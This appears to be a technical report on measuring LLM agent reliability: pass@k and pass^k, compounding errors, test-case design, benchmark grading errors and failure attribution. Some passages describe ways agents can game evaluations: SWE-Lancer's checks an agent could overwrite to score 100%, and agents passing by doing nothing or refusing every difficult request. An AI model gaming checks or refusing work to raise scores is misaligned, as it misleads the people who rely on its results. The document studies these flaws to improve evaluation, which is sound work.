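Suppose a tester runs one case n times and c runs succeed. The tester wants to know how likely it is that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k), and how likely it is that all k succeed (pass^k). Both can be estimated by picking k of the n runs at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(n, k) possible selections. C(c, k) of them contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. So

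```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

For a whole test, the tester calculates these for each case and averages them over the cases.

Take a case with 20 runs, of which 15 succeeded, and k = 5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five runs, and 3,003 of them contain only successes:

```
pass^5 = 3003 / 15504     = 19.4%
pass@5 = 1 − 1 / 15504    = 99.99%
```

An agent with a 75% success rate on one run would thus get this case right five times in a row about a fifth of the time. The shortcut 0.75^5 gives 23.7%, but this method overestimates on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

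*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume earlier runs leave nothing behind that affects later ones. In these formulas, n must also be the number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a program that used the number of checks within a single run instead. An agent that passed four of ten checks got a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passed two of five got 100%, although each had made only one attempt and failed more than half of its checks.

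If an agent fails every run of a case, its estimated pass@k is zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the agent's true chance of success may still be above zero.

Two invented agents show why the average success rate isn't enough:

| Agent | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
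| Solves every case half the time | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

A company could use the agent that always solves the same half of the tasks by sending the other half to its staff. It would have to check every result from the other agent. Retrying would help that agent only if someone can recognise a successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm, which may be true of a draft SQL query. A failed attempt at a flight change may already have cancelled the flight, so pass^k matters more for a booking agent.

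### How consistent current agents are

Microsoft ran ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks 20 times with each model. The table adds one newer model from Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B:

| Model | One run | At least once in 20 | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

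GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks in all 20 runs, failed 45 in every run, and passed the other 334, about two-thirds of the total, in only some runs. Its average pass rate of 65.36% doesn't show this split. If it had a 65.36% chance of passing each task on each run, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.02% of tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 look equally good on one run. Over repeated runs, Kimi solved far more tasks at least once, but Opus repeated its successes on more than four times as many tasks as Kimi did. Kimi may have more to gain from retries or further training, and Opus is the safer choice for unattended work. The difference between GPT-5.4 and the newer Claude Opus 5 is larger still. Opus 5 scores only about a point higher on one run but passes 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times.

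In Princeton University's reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues found much slower progress. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. For each task they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed, and averaged the results. A task that passes five times out of five scores 1, four out of five gives 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. A task that always fails also scores 1, so this measure makes sense only alongside the success rate.

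Consistency was low across all the models. Over the two years, their accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability here also covers how models respond to disturbances and how well they predict their own failures. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, although a small model that reliably fails the hard tasks would also score well on their measure.

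Holistic Agent Leaderboard's updated *Key Findings* still describes consistency as low and reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. It recommends repeating tests at regular intervals because an agent can get worse without any visible change. The study used only one surrounding program for each set of tasks and didn't include Claude Opus 5, whose ThinkingBox results suggest that consistency can improve even when the average hardly changes.

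ShellBench, released in November 2026, tests everyday work such as reconciling receipts or choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports 53,100 runs on 100 tasks, with 12 models and five surrounding programs, one of them from Koc's own organisation, the OpenClaw Foundation. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 62.5% on a single attempt. It succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time and in all three 48.8% of the time, so all three attempts had the same result about three-quarters of the time. Some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge model.

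*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) later extended the study to 84,600 runs and 19 models. The average agent passed 42.9% of single attempts. Over three attempts, it passed at least once 59.9% of the time and all three times 26.5% of the time. The criteria are strict. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right place in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, they failed only because they didn't name the files behind the choice. A company that doesn't need those file names would find the same agents much more dependable on that task.

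### Errors over many steps

Similar arithmetic applies within a run. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently, and one mistake ruins the task, then

```
10 steps:   0.95^10  = 59.9%
100 steps:  0.95^100 = 0.6%
```

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that a low score on long tasks therefore does not prove that an agent is especially weak at them.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it corrects four out of five, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing ten steps rises to 90%. Recovery depends heavily on whether the agent finds out that something went wrong. In a simulated survival world, *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though one had the same kind of command rejected 468 times before seven attempts succeeded. The agents had more trouble with steps that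 no error message prompted them to take.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, because an unnoticed mistake makes the next one more likely. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step in a programming task was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a right one. Part of this difference may be because hard steps come in groups. But *Benchmarking the Residual* also cites an experiment in which agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% when each bug came with correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

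Measured results fall both above and below the prediction. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The ten models in the study averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the formula predicts for a model with the average score. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law, and suggests that long runs tend to go either well or completely wrong.

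A tester can use the baseline to find out which of these effects dominates. The agent first does each stage of a long job separately, starting from correct records, and then does the whole job. If it completes the whole job much less often than the product of its stage success rates predicts, its early mistakes are probably spoiling later stages. If it completes the job more often than predicted, it is probably recovering from some of its early mistakes.

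### Choosing the cases

Repeated runs can't make up for a poor choice of cases. A tester can draw them from real requests, documented rules, boundary cases and past failures. These are examples for the invented airline:

| Source | Case | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Real request | A traveller wants to fly a day later in the same cabin | New date, same cabin, 40 euros charged |
| Documented rule | A traveller on a Standard fare asks for a second date change | Refusal, no change |
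| Boundary case | Premium economy has exactly one free seat on the new date | The change goes through |
| Past failure | The agent once put a traveller in economy, and economy has free seats again | The traveller stays in premium economy |

The procedure starts with real requests, because people who invent requests tend to make them clearer than customers do. Koc and colleagues began with about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants, from users who had agreed to share them. A program grouped similar requests. A model then read 100 from each of the 250 largest groups, kept the 233 groups that made sense, and wrote a typical scenario for each. Developers built the tasks from these scenarios. Two people checked the files and the simulated applications for each task, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished version. A company with a few thousand conversations can sort a random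 sample by hand and take cases from every kind of request.

If the score is meant to predict how often the agent will succeed in use, common requests should make up the same share of the test cases as they do of actual requests. Rare but expensive requests should have extra cases, scored separately so they don't distort the average.

Next, the tester goes through the policy and writes an allowed and a forbidden request for each rule. Working from a list of rules matters because people and models tend to test what normally happens. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) describes a model-written function that divides a sum of money among n people. It should report an error if n is zero, but it returned an empty list. Tests written from a list of the rules included such invalid inputs, but tests that a model wrote without one did not.

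For every rule with a limit, the tester then adds cases just below, exactly at and just above that limit. For instance, if customers can cancel free of charge within 24 hours of booking, the test bookings should be 23 hours and 59 minutes, exactly 24 hours, and 24 hours and one minute old. If the policy doesn't settle whether a booking that is exactly 24 hours old qualifies, the tester should have the policy fixed before testing the agent.

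Finally, each confirmed failure in real use becomes a test case, with a copy of the relevant starting records but no personal details. The case stays in the test permanently because a later change to the model or its instructions may bring the failure back after it is fixed.

Important cases also need more than one wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

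### Letting a model write the tests

Models can produce cases much faster than people. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, present AgentEval, which tests an agent using only its chat interface. It works in four steps:

1. A model holds 12 short conversations with the agent, or 16 with a more complex banking agent, to find out what it does.
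2. It turns the successful conversations into functional tests, which repeat the same work.
3. It maps the steps it has seen, such as a request for confirmation, and writes boundary tests that disturb the conversation at those steps.
4. Another part of the system plays the customer in each test, and a judge model reads the conversation and gives a verdict.

The researchers tried AgentEval on agents for τ³-bench's airline, shop, telephone company and bank. On average, 87–97% of the functional tests were valid, and they covered 72–95% of each agent's documented behaviours. The boundary tests, at most 50 per agent, covered 39 to 46 different boundaries. In one, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking the customer to confirm. In another, the agent quoted $25 for a change and then charged $83.

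People still have to check what such a system finds. A second model, with access to the agents' code and records, attributed 150 of the failed runs to real faults, but the researchers read those runs and confirmed only 86. AgentEval can't detect a false report of success if nothing in the conversation shows that it's false. The expected prices in its functional tests come from the agent's earlier answers, so a price that the agent always gets wrong could become the expected result.

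A model that writes both an answer and its test can repeat its misreading in the test. If it takes "by a day" to mean a day later, it will move the Lisbon booking to 15 May and write a test that expects 15 May. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, warn of this risk for software that agents write, but the problem didn't occur in their experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services five times each and all 15 programs were correct.

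However, its tests were incomplete. Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, and the tests the model had written alongside its own programs caught 85.1% of them. When the same model wrote tests in a fresh conversation from the specification alone, they caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5's tests, written the same way, caught only 85.1%, so in this experiment a fresh start helped more than using a different company's model. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the weaker result may reflect GPT-5.5's ability. Neither arrangement guarantees a correct reading of the specification, so a person should approve the expected results against the request and the rules before the agent runs.

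### What a good result still leaves open

Suppose an agent passes 100 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^100. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^100 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%
```

The agent could therefore still fail about three times in 100. A good approximation for other clean results is 3 divided by the number of runs, unless the number is small:

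| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

By this calculation, an agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a ThinkingBox task could still have a failure rate of almost 14% on that task. To show that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests, a test needs about 300 runs without a failure, each on a different request drawn at random from those the agent will receive.

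Ten runs of each of ten cases also make 100 runs, but they cover only ten requests. Suppose the agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 10% of real requests. Ten randomly chosen cases will include none of that kind 35% of the time, however often the tester repeats them. One hundred different cases would almost certainly include at least one.

For an average score, the effect of repeats depends on where the variation comes from. With m randomly chosen cases and r runs of each,

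```
variance of the average = B / m + W / (m × r)
```

B is the variation in success rates between cases, and W is the average variation between runs of one case. Repeats reduce only the part that contains W. The two invented agents from earlier are the extremes, since one varies only between cases and the other only between runs. This table gives the standard error of their 50% score, in percentage points:

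| Test | Always solves the same half | Solves every case half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, 1 run each | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 50 cases, 10 runs each | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 500 cases, 1 run each | 2.2 | 2.2 |

If writing a new case takes no more effort than repeating an old one, a tester who wants an accurate average should therefore use every run on a new case. But good cases take much longer to write than to run, and a single run can't show whether the agent is consistent. A sensible compromise is to run every case a few times, and to run those where a failure would do serious damage many more times.

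Comparing two versions of an agent takes fewer cases, because both can attempt the same ones. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the cases whose result changed between versions. The paper counts a case as solved only if all its runs pass. Suppose a new version newly solves 12 cases and no longer solves four. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the tester should add cases before concluding that the new version is better.

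## When the test's verdict is wrong

The formulas for repeated runs assume that every recorded pass or fail is correct, but some are wrong. A false pass is a wrong result that the test accepts, and a false fail is a right result that it rejects. Faulty reference queries in BIRD and Spider 2.0 cause both, and so do the automatic checkers for summaries. Tests of bookings and tickets can also be wrong, even though a program does the comparison.

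### What grading errors do to a score

Suppose an agent gets the right result in 90% of runs, and its test rejects 10% of right results and accepts 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 runs, this happens:

| | Test passes it | Test fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong result | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

The agent scores 81.5%, which is 8.5 points too low. Of the 185 recorded failures, 90 (49%) are the test's errors. A developer who studies the failures to improve the agent would therefore spend about half the time on runs where the agent did nothing wrong.

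If a is the agent's true success rate, f the share of right results that the test fails, and w the share of wrong results that it passes, then

```
score = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × w
a     = (score − w) / (1 − f − w)
```

The second line recovers the true rate from the score, here (0.815 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.9. To use it, the tester has to estimate f and w by having people read a sample of runs. Both rates can differ between agents.

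The same test becomes less useful as agents improve:

| True success rate | Score | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 49% |
| 98% | 88.3% | 84% |

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. An agent that is right a third of the time would score exactly a third on this test, although one verdict in 15 would be wrong. An accurate average therefore doesn't prove that the individual verdicts are accurate, which matters to anyone who trains a model on them, as Microsoft did with ThinkingBox.

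The effect of a test's errors on repeated runs depends on whether they fall on the same tasks each time. If 10% of the tasks have a wrong expected result, an agent that is always right fails those tasks in every run, and its pass^5 (the share of tasks it passes in all five runs) is 90%. If a judge model rejects 10% of right results at random in each run, the same agent's pass^5 falls to 0.9^5, or 59%. More runs would average out the judge's random errors on each task, but they would never reveal a wrong expected result.

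### Ninety-two wrong verdicts in four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often well-known tests of tool-using agents give wrong verdicts. (Koren and colleagues' study of τ³-bench has the same main title.) Three experts read the full records of 496 runs and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The reading took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run.

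| Benchmark | What decides the verdict | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Final database and statements in the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A judge model compares the answer with a list of claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 4 | Calls and the state of a simulated system | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A judge model applies newly written criteria | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
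| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The audit used only one agent per benchmark (Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the rest), and another agent might trigger different errors. The rates are therefore rough, but they show that neither exact comparison nor a judge model is reliable on its own.

Of the 11 errors in τ²-bench, eight were false fails and three were false passes. The two kinds partly cancelled out, so the benchmark's score was only 4.5 points too low.

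One of the false fails concerns flights, although the audit lists it under retail. A customer asked the agent to cancel reservations XEHM4B and 59XX6W and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, 7WPL39 for $402 and 3EMQJ6 for $306. The agent answered $708, carried out the cancellations and an upgrade the customer had also requested, and repeated the total at the end. All five expected tool calls and the final database matched. But the test also searched the last message for the characters "1628" and failed the run because they were missing. The expected total of $1,628 included flights that the customer had just asked to cancel, so an agent that made the same mistake as the test's author would have passed.

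In one false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the expected database was the same as the starting one and nothing else in the test required a return.

Many of the Berkeley leaderboard's wrong verdicts came from comparing too much. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks. The test marked 25 of them as failed, 20 because of a mismatch in the simulated system's state. Some of these mismatches were real failures, such as a missing action. Others came from a difference in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the request, or arose because the test stopped before the agent could correct itself.

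LiveMCPBench's errors are harder to locate because its criteria change. For each task, a model first writes a list of key points from the request, and a judge model then grades the run against them, so a second grading can use a stricter or looser list. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the benchmark 23 times with the same set-up, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is close to the roughly 4.7 points expected by chance if each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% probability of passing, the average across runs.

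The agent's own behaviour also varied between these runs, so the judge didn't cause the whole spread. A tester can measure the judge's share by saving one set of runs and grading it several times.

### An agent that does nothing

The customer with the two orders got no help, and the run still passed. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this, an agent that returns an empty response to every request. It passed 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. It passed 6% of the retail tasks.

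The empty agent passes because the user in those tasks asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. A few other tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text from the database. An agent that printed the entire database would pass those too and score 40% on the airline tasks.

Tests should include forbidden requests, but a single average score doesn't show how the agent handled them. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 need no change. An agent that scores 60% could have passed all 19 of these and only 11 of the other 31, just by refusing everything difficult. The tester should report the two groups separately and require the agent to give its reason when it refuses.

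Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found faults in how seven of them judge results. SWE-Lancer, a test of programming agents, kept its checks in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the checks with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. Errors in OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, lowered scores instead. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

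### Half of the airline tasks

τ-bench's airline tasks had other problems besides false passes on forbidden requests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores can't be trusted until someone has read the run records, and uses these tasks as its example. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two judge models then read the failed runs alongside the policy and the expected result, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

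They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected result broke the airline's own policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The Amazon audit in *SABER* describes similar faults in detail:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The expected result breaks a rule | The agent should give a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy requires the customer to change or cancel first, and this customer wants neither |
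| The expected result has a wrong detail | New bookings name Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson instead of Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
| The test accepts only one of several right results | A booking without bags passes, but the same booking with three free bags fails |
| The request is ambiguous | The customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file |

Across 13 agents, the average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks five times in a row. The difference is partly due to the audit method, though. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults in failed runs and instructed the judge models to skip any run that had passed. This method can find false fails but not false passes, so the scores on the remaining tasks may be somewhat too high.

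Auditors don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty either. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. Of the judge models, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but they also flagged 12 and nine tasks, respectively, that the researchers considered sound. A model can therefore list tasks that may be faulty, but people have to decide which ones are.

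Princeton's reliability leaderboard dropped 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks and now uses the other 26 for its main results. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a highest accuracy of 83.1% on these 26 tasks, compared with 58.8% on the original 50. Dropping tasks is quick, but each remaining task now counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, and the rules the dropped tasks covered may go untested.

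Amazon's team corrected the tasks instead. They also added detail to unclear instructions, which they had found in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. Three models then scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
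| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. The original scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but chance can't explain why GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen3 only nine. GPT-5 probably followed the written policy more often in tasks where the expected result contradicted it. Clearer instructions may also have helped some models more than others. Either way, the formula for recovering the true rate would have given wrong results here if a tester had applied the same error rates to all three models.

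Sierra has since adopted many of Amazon's corrections for τ³-bench, along with others from outside contributors, including Anthropic.

### A judge model against the database

In Im's November 2026 comparison, the judge model gave consistent verdicts but agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini produced the 2,160 runs on 90 airline and shop tasks. The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation and its tool calls but not the policy or the expected result. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the database check failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the check passed.

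To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any automatic verdict, and Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160. A third method was the crude rule that asks only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred. This table converts Im's figures into the two error rates, and adds the success rate that each method would report:

| Method | Agreement with people | Wrong results passed | Right results failed | Reported success rate |
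|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 82% | 16% | 20% | 53% |
| Crude rule | 77% | 50% | 3% | 77% |
| Judge with the policy | 62% | 88% | 0% | 95% |
| Judge | 58% | 92% | 3% | 95% |

According to the human labels, the agents succeeded in about 57% of runs. A company using only the judge would have believed that they almost always succeeded. The database check came close to the true rate, but partly because it passed some wrong results and failed a fifth of the right ones, and these errors cancelled out. With 120 labelled runs, all of these figures are uncertain by several percentage points, and the difference between the database check and the crude rule in estimating the success rate could be due to chance.

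The crude rule caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled runs, but it could hardly have missed them, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no changes. The rule is much weaker on other mistakes. People thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the records in 53 runs, and the rule caught 24 of them. In most of the runs it missed, the agent made a necessary change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

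Im suggests that companies could use the rule on live conversations by specifying which types of request should lead to a change. This would work for some requests, but a cancellation may be allowed on one fare and forbidden on another, so companies would often have to look up the booking before applying the rule.

A better judge model helped only in part. Im also gave the 120 runs to stronger models, this time with the full conversations:

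| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Crude rule | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. The policy barely affected the weaker judges but made the strongest one reject almost everything. All the judges came from one company, and a better prompt might have produced a better balance. But a team that switched from one of these judges to another would see its agent's score move by tens of points even though the agent hadn't changed.

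People also found it hard to judge whether a run complied with the policy. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after they clarified the criterion. None of the four methods in the first table did better than labeling every run compliant.

### Exact checks or a judge

The best argument for exact checks is that someone can repair them. An expected total of $1,628 is wrong in the same way for every agent and run, so once a reader notices the error, one correction fixes it in all future verdicts and, if the old runs are still available, in past ones too. An agent's pleasant closing message doesn't affect a database comparison. When two versions of an agent get different scores, the tester also knows that the comparison itself hasn't changed.

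Exact checks give the wrong verdict when an agent finds a right answer that the test writer didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. If the rules allowed the booking, the agent met the request and the test was wrong, even if a real airline would want to close the loophole. A judge model could have marked the booking as correct. Judge models can also grade explanations, refusals and responses to requests for which nobody has worked out an expected result.

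A test can combine these strengths by using each method for a separate task. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in which a program first checks the facts, such as whether a file or a calendar entry exists. A judge model then assesses only qualities like tone or the clarity of a confirmation, and can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of the benchmark's 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. In the other 19, the benchmark failed runs that the experts considered correct. It passed none of the 55 runs that they considered wrong.

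With only 55 wrong runs, the true rate of false passes could still be about 5%. The errors were also unevenly spread across the six models. Tool-Veritas failed none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 66 correct results but six of GPT-4o mini's 64. Its tasks differ from those in the four audited benchmarks, so 95.5% isn't directly comparable with their rates.

The result supports ThinkingBox's approach of using exact checks for the records and a judge model only for wording that a program can't assess. Where no expected results exist, a judge is more useful for choosing which conversations people should read than for producing a success rate.

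### Testing the test

Before measuring a real agent, a tester should run a few that can't do the job, such as one that ends every conversation immediately, one that transfers every customer to a human, and one that copies everything it can read into its reply. If one of these passes a task, either the right outcome was to change nothing or the test is faulty. The tester should also replay the reference calls for every task, because a test is broken if its own reference solution fails.

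These checks don't catch an expected result that is wrong but consistent, so people have to read the tasks as well. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which simulates emotional customers, replayed its reference calls and then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. Of these, 101 (17%) needed correcting. For some tasks that every model had failed, a person did the agent's job with the same kind of tools to confirm that the task was possible.

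Once the first agents have run, people should read a random sample of passes and a random sample of fails, without knowing which is which. The samples also give a corrected success rate:

```
corrected rate = score × share of passes that are right
               + (1 − score) × share of fails that are right
```

If a tester reads 50 passes and 50 fails from the agent that scored 81.5%, they will probably find that the agent was right in about 24 of the fails and in all or nearly all of the passes. If it was right in all 50 passes, the corrected rate is 0.815 × 1 + 0.185 × 0.48, or 90.4%, close to the true 90%. Even then, the false-pass share could be almost 6%, which would lower the corrected rate to about 86%. The uncertainty here comes mostly from the passes, so any extra reading time should go to them, even though the fails are more interesting to read. At 11 minutes per run, the 100 runs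 take about 18 hours.

If a judge model contributes to the verdict, the tester can use the same labels to measure its two error rates. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using runs that weren't used to write the judge's instructions, because a prompt adjusted to fit certain runs will look better on those runs than on new ones. The labelled set needs enough wrong results, including some where the conversation went smoothly but the records are wrong, because Im's judges missed these. The tester should repeat the measurement after any change to the judge's model, its prompt or the documents it receives.

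Evaluators should correct the expected results before ranking agents, because corrections can reverse the order, as they did for GPT-5 on the airline tasks and for the text-to-SQL agents on BIRD. The people making the corrections shouldn't know which agents will gain from them. Regrading the old runs is enough only if the request, the rules and the starting records haven't changed. Otherwise, all agents have to run again on the corrected tasks, since a clearer request, for example, can change what an agent does as well as how the test grades it.

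## What the record of a run adds to the comparison

Even a correct verdict doesn't explain why a run failed. A run can also pass despite a fault, because an agent may reach the right result improperly, for instance by cancelling a booking without checking whether the rules allow it. The run record helps with both problems.

### Finding the faulty step

In this invented run, the agent should have moved reservation K7Q2 to 15 May in premium economy, but it put the traveller in economy. For the last column, the tester restored everything as it stood after each step, let the agent finish ten times from there, and counted the right results:

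| Step | What the agent does | What it gets back | Right results in 10 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up K7Q2 | 14 May, premium economy, Standard fare | 9 |
| 2 | Searches for seats on 15 May, then notes that premium economy is full | Economy 12, premium economy 3, business 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Looks up the fare rules | One date change, 40 euros | 2 |
| 4 | Tells the traveller that only economy is left | The traveller reluctantly accepts | 0 |
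| 5 | Checks the card on file | Valid | 0 |
| 6 | Calls the change tool with the cabin "economy" | Confirmed | 0 |

Comparing the records leads to step six, where the agent sent the wrong cabin. A developer who looked only there might rewrite the change tool's description, but that wouldn't help, because the call matched what the agent believed and what the traveller had accepted. The mistake began at step two, when the agent misread the zero for business class as the figure for premium economy. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from later steps that carry it out, pass it on or expose it. Here, the agent passed the error on at step four and wrote it into the booking at step six.

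The tester can find and confirm the cause in four steps:

1. Find the first step after which success was no longer likely. In a long run, it saves time to try the middle of the record first and then search the half that contains the drop.
2. Label the mistake in a few words, such as "misread a search result".
3. Change one thing. Here, the tester replaces the agent's note with "premium economy has three seats" and leaves the rest alone.
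4. Let the agent continue from that point several times, and do the same without the change.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because the agent succeeds in two out of ten despite its mistake, so one success after the repair would be weak evidence. If nine out of ten repaired runs succeed, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a difference that large would arise only about 0.5% of the time if the repair did nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly repeats a step many times and measures how the distribution of results shifts.

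The record shows where the run went wrong but doesn't fix the problem. The developer might change the search tool to return one cabin per line, and would then have to rerun the whole case.

*TrajAudit* (2026) tested such repairs on 30 failed runs by coding agents. The researchers corrected the step that annotators had marked as the earliest decisive error, then let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the marked step was the only cause. A repair at a later step can work too. If the traveller had replied at step four that the airline's website showed free seats in premium economy, the agent might have searched again and booked correctly. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore gives credit for a diagnosis if acting on it makes the run succeed, even if the repair comes after the original mistake.

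### How well people and models agree on the step

Restarting a run partway through requires saved copies of the databases, the conversation and the simulated customer's state. Without these, a person or a judge model has to read the finished record and name the faulty step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that a reader can't tell what caused the failure from what merely happened in the same run. For example, the agent in the invented run also told the traveller something false at step four, and a reader could easily blame that message for the failure.

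Labels are also of little use unless the readers who assign them agree with each other. In *TrajAudit*, two people marked the earliest decisive error in coding runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people did the same for several kinds of run, including τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. *ReCast* (2026) had three judge models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) name the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. *FALAT* (2026) compared an automatic method's answers with labelled steps on two sets of runs.

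| Work | Who names the step | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TrajAudit* | Two people | Kappa of 0.78 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Three people, on τ²-bench runs | Kappa of 0.91 |
| *ReCast* | Three judge models | All agreed on 51% of runs, and two of three on another 23% |
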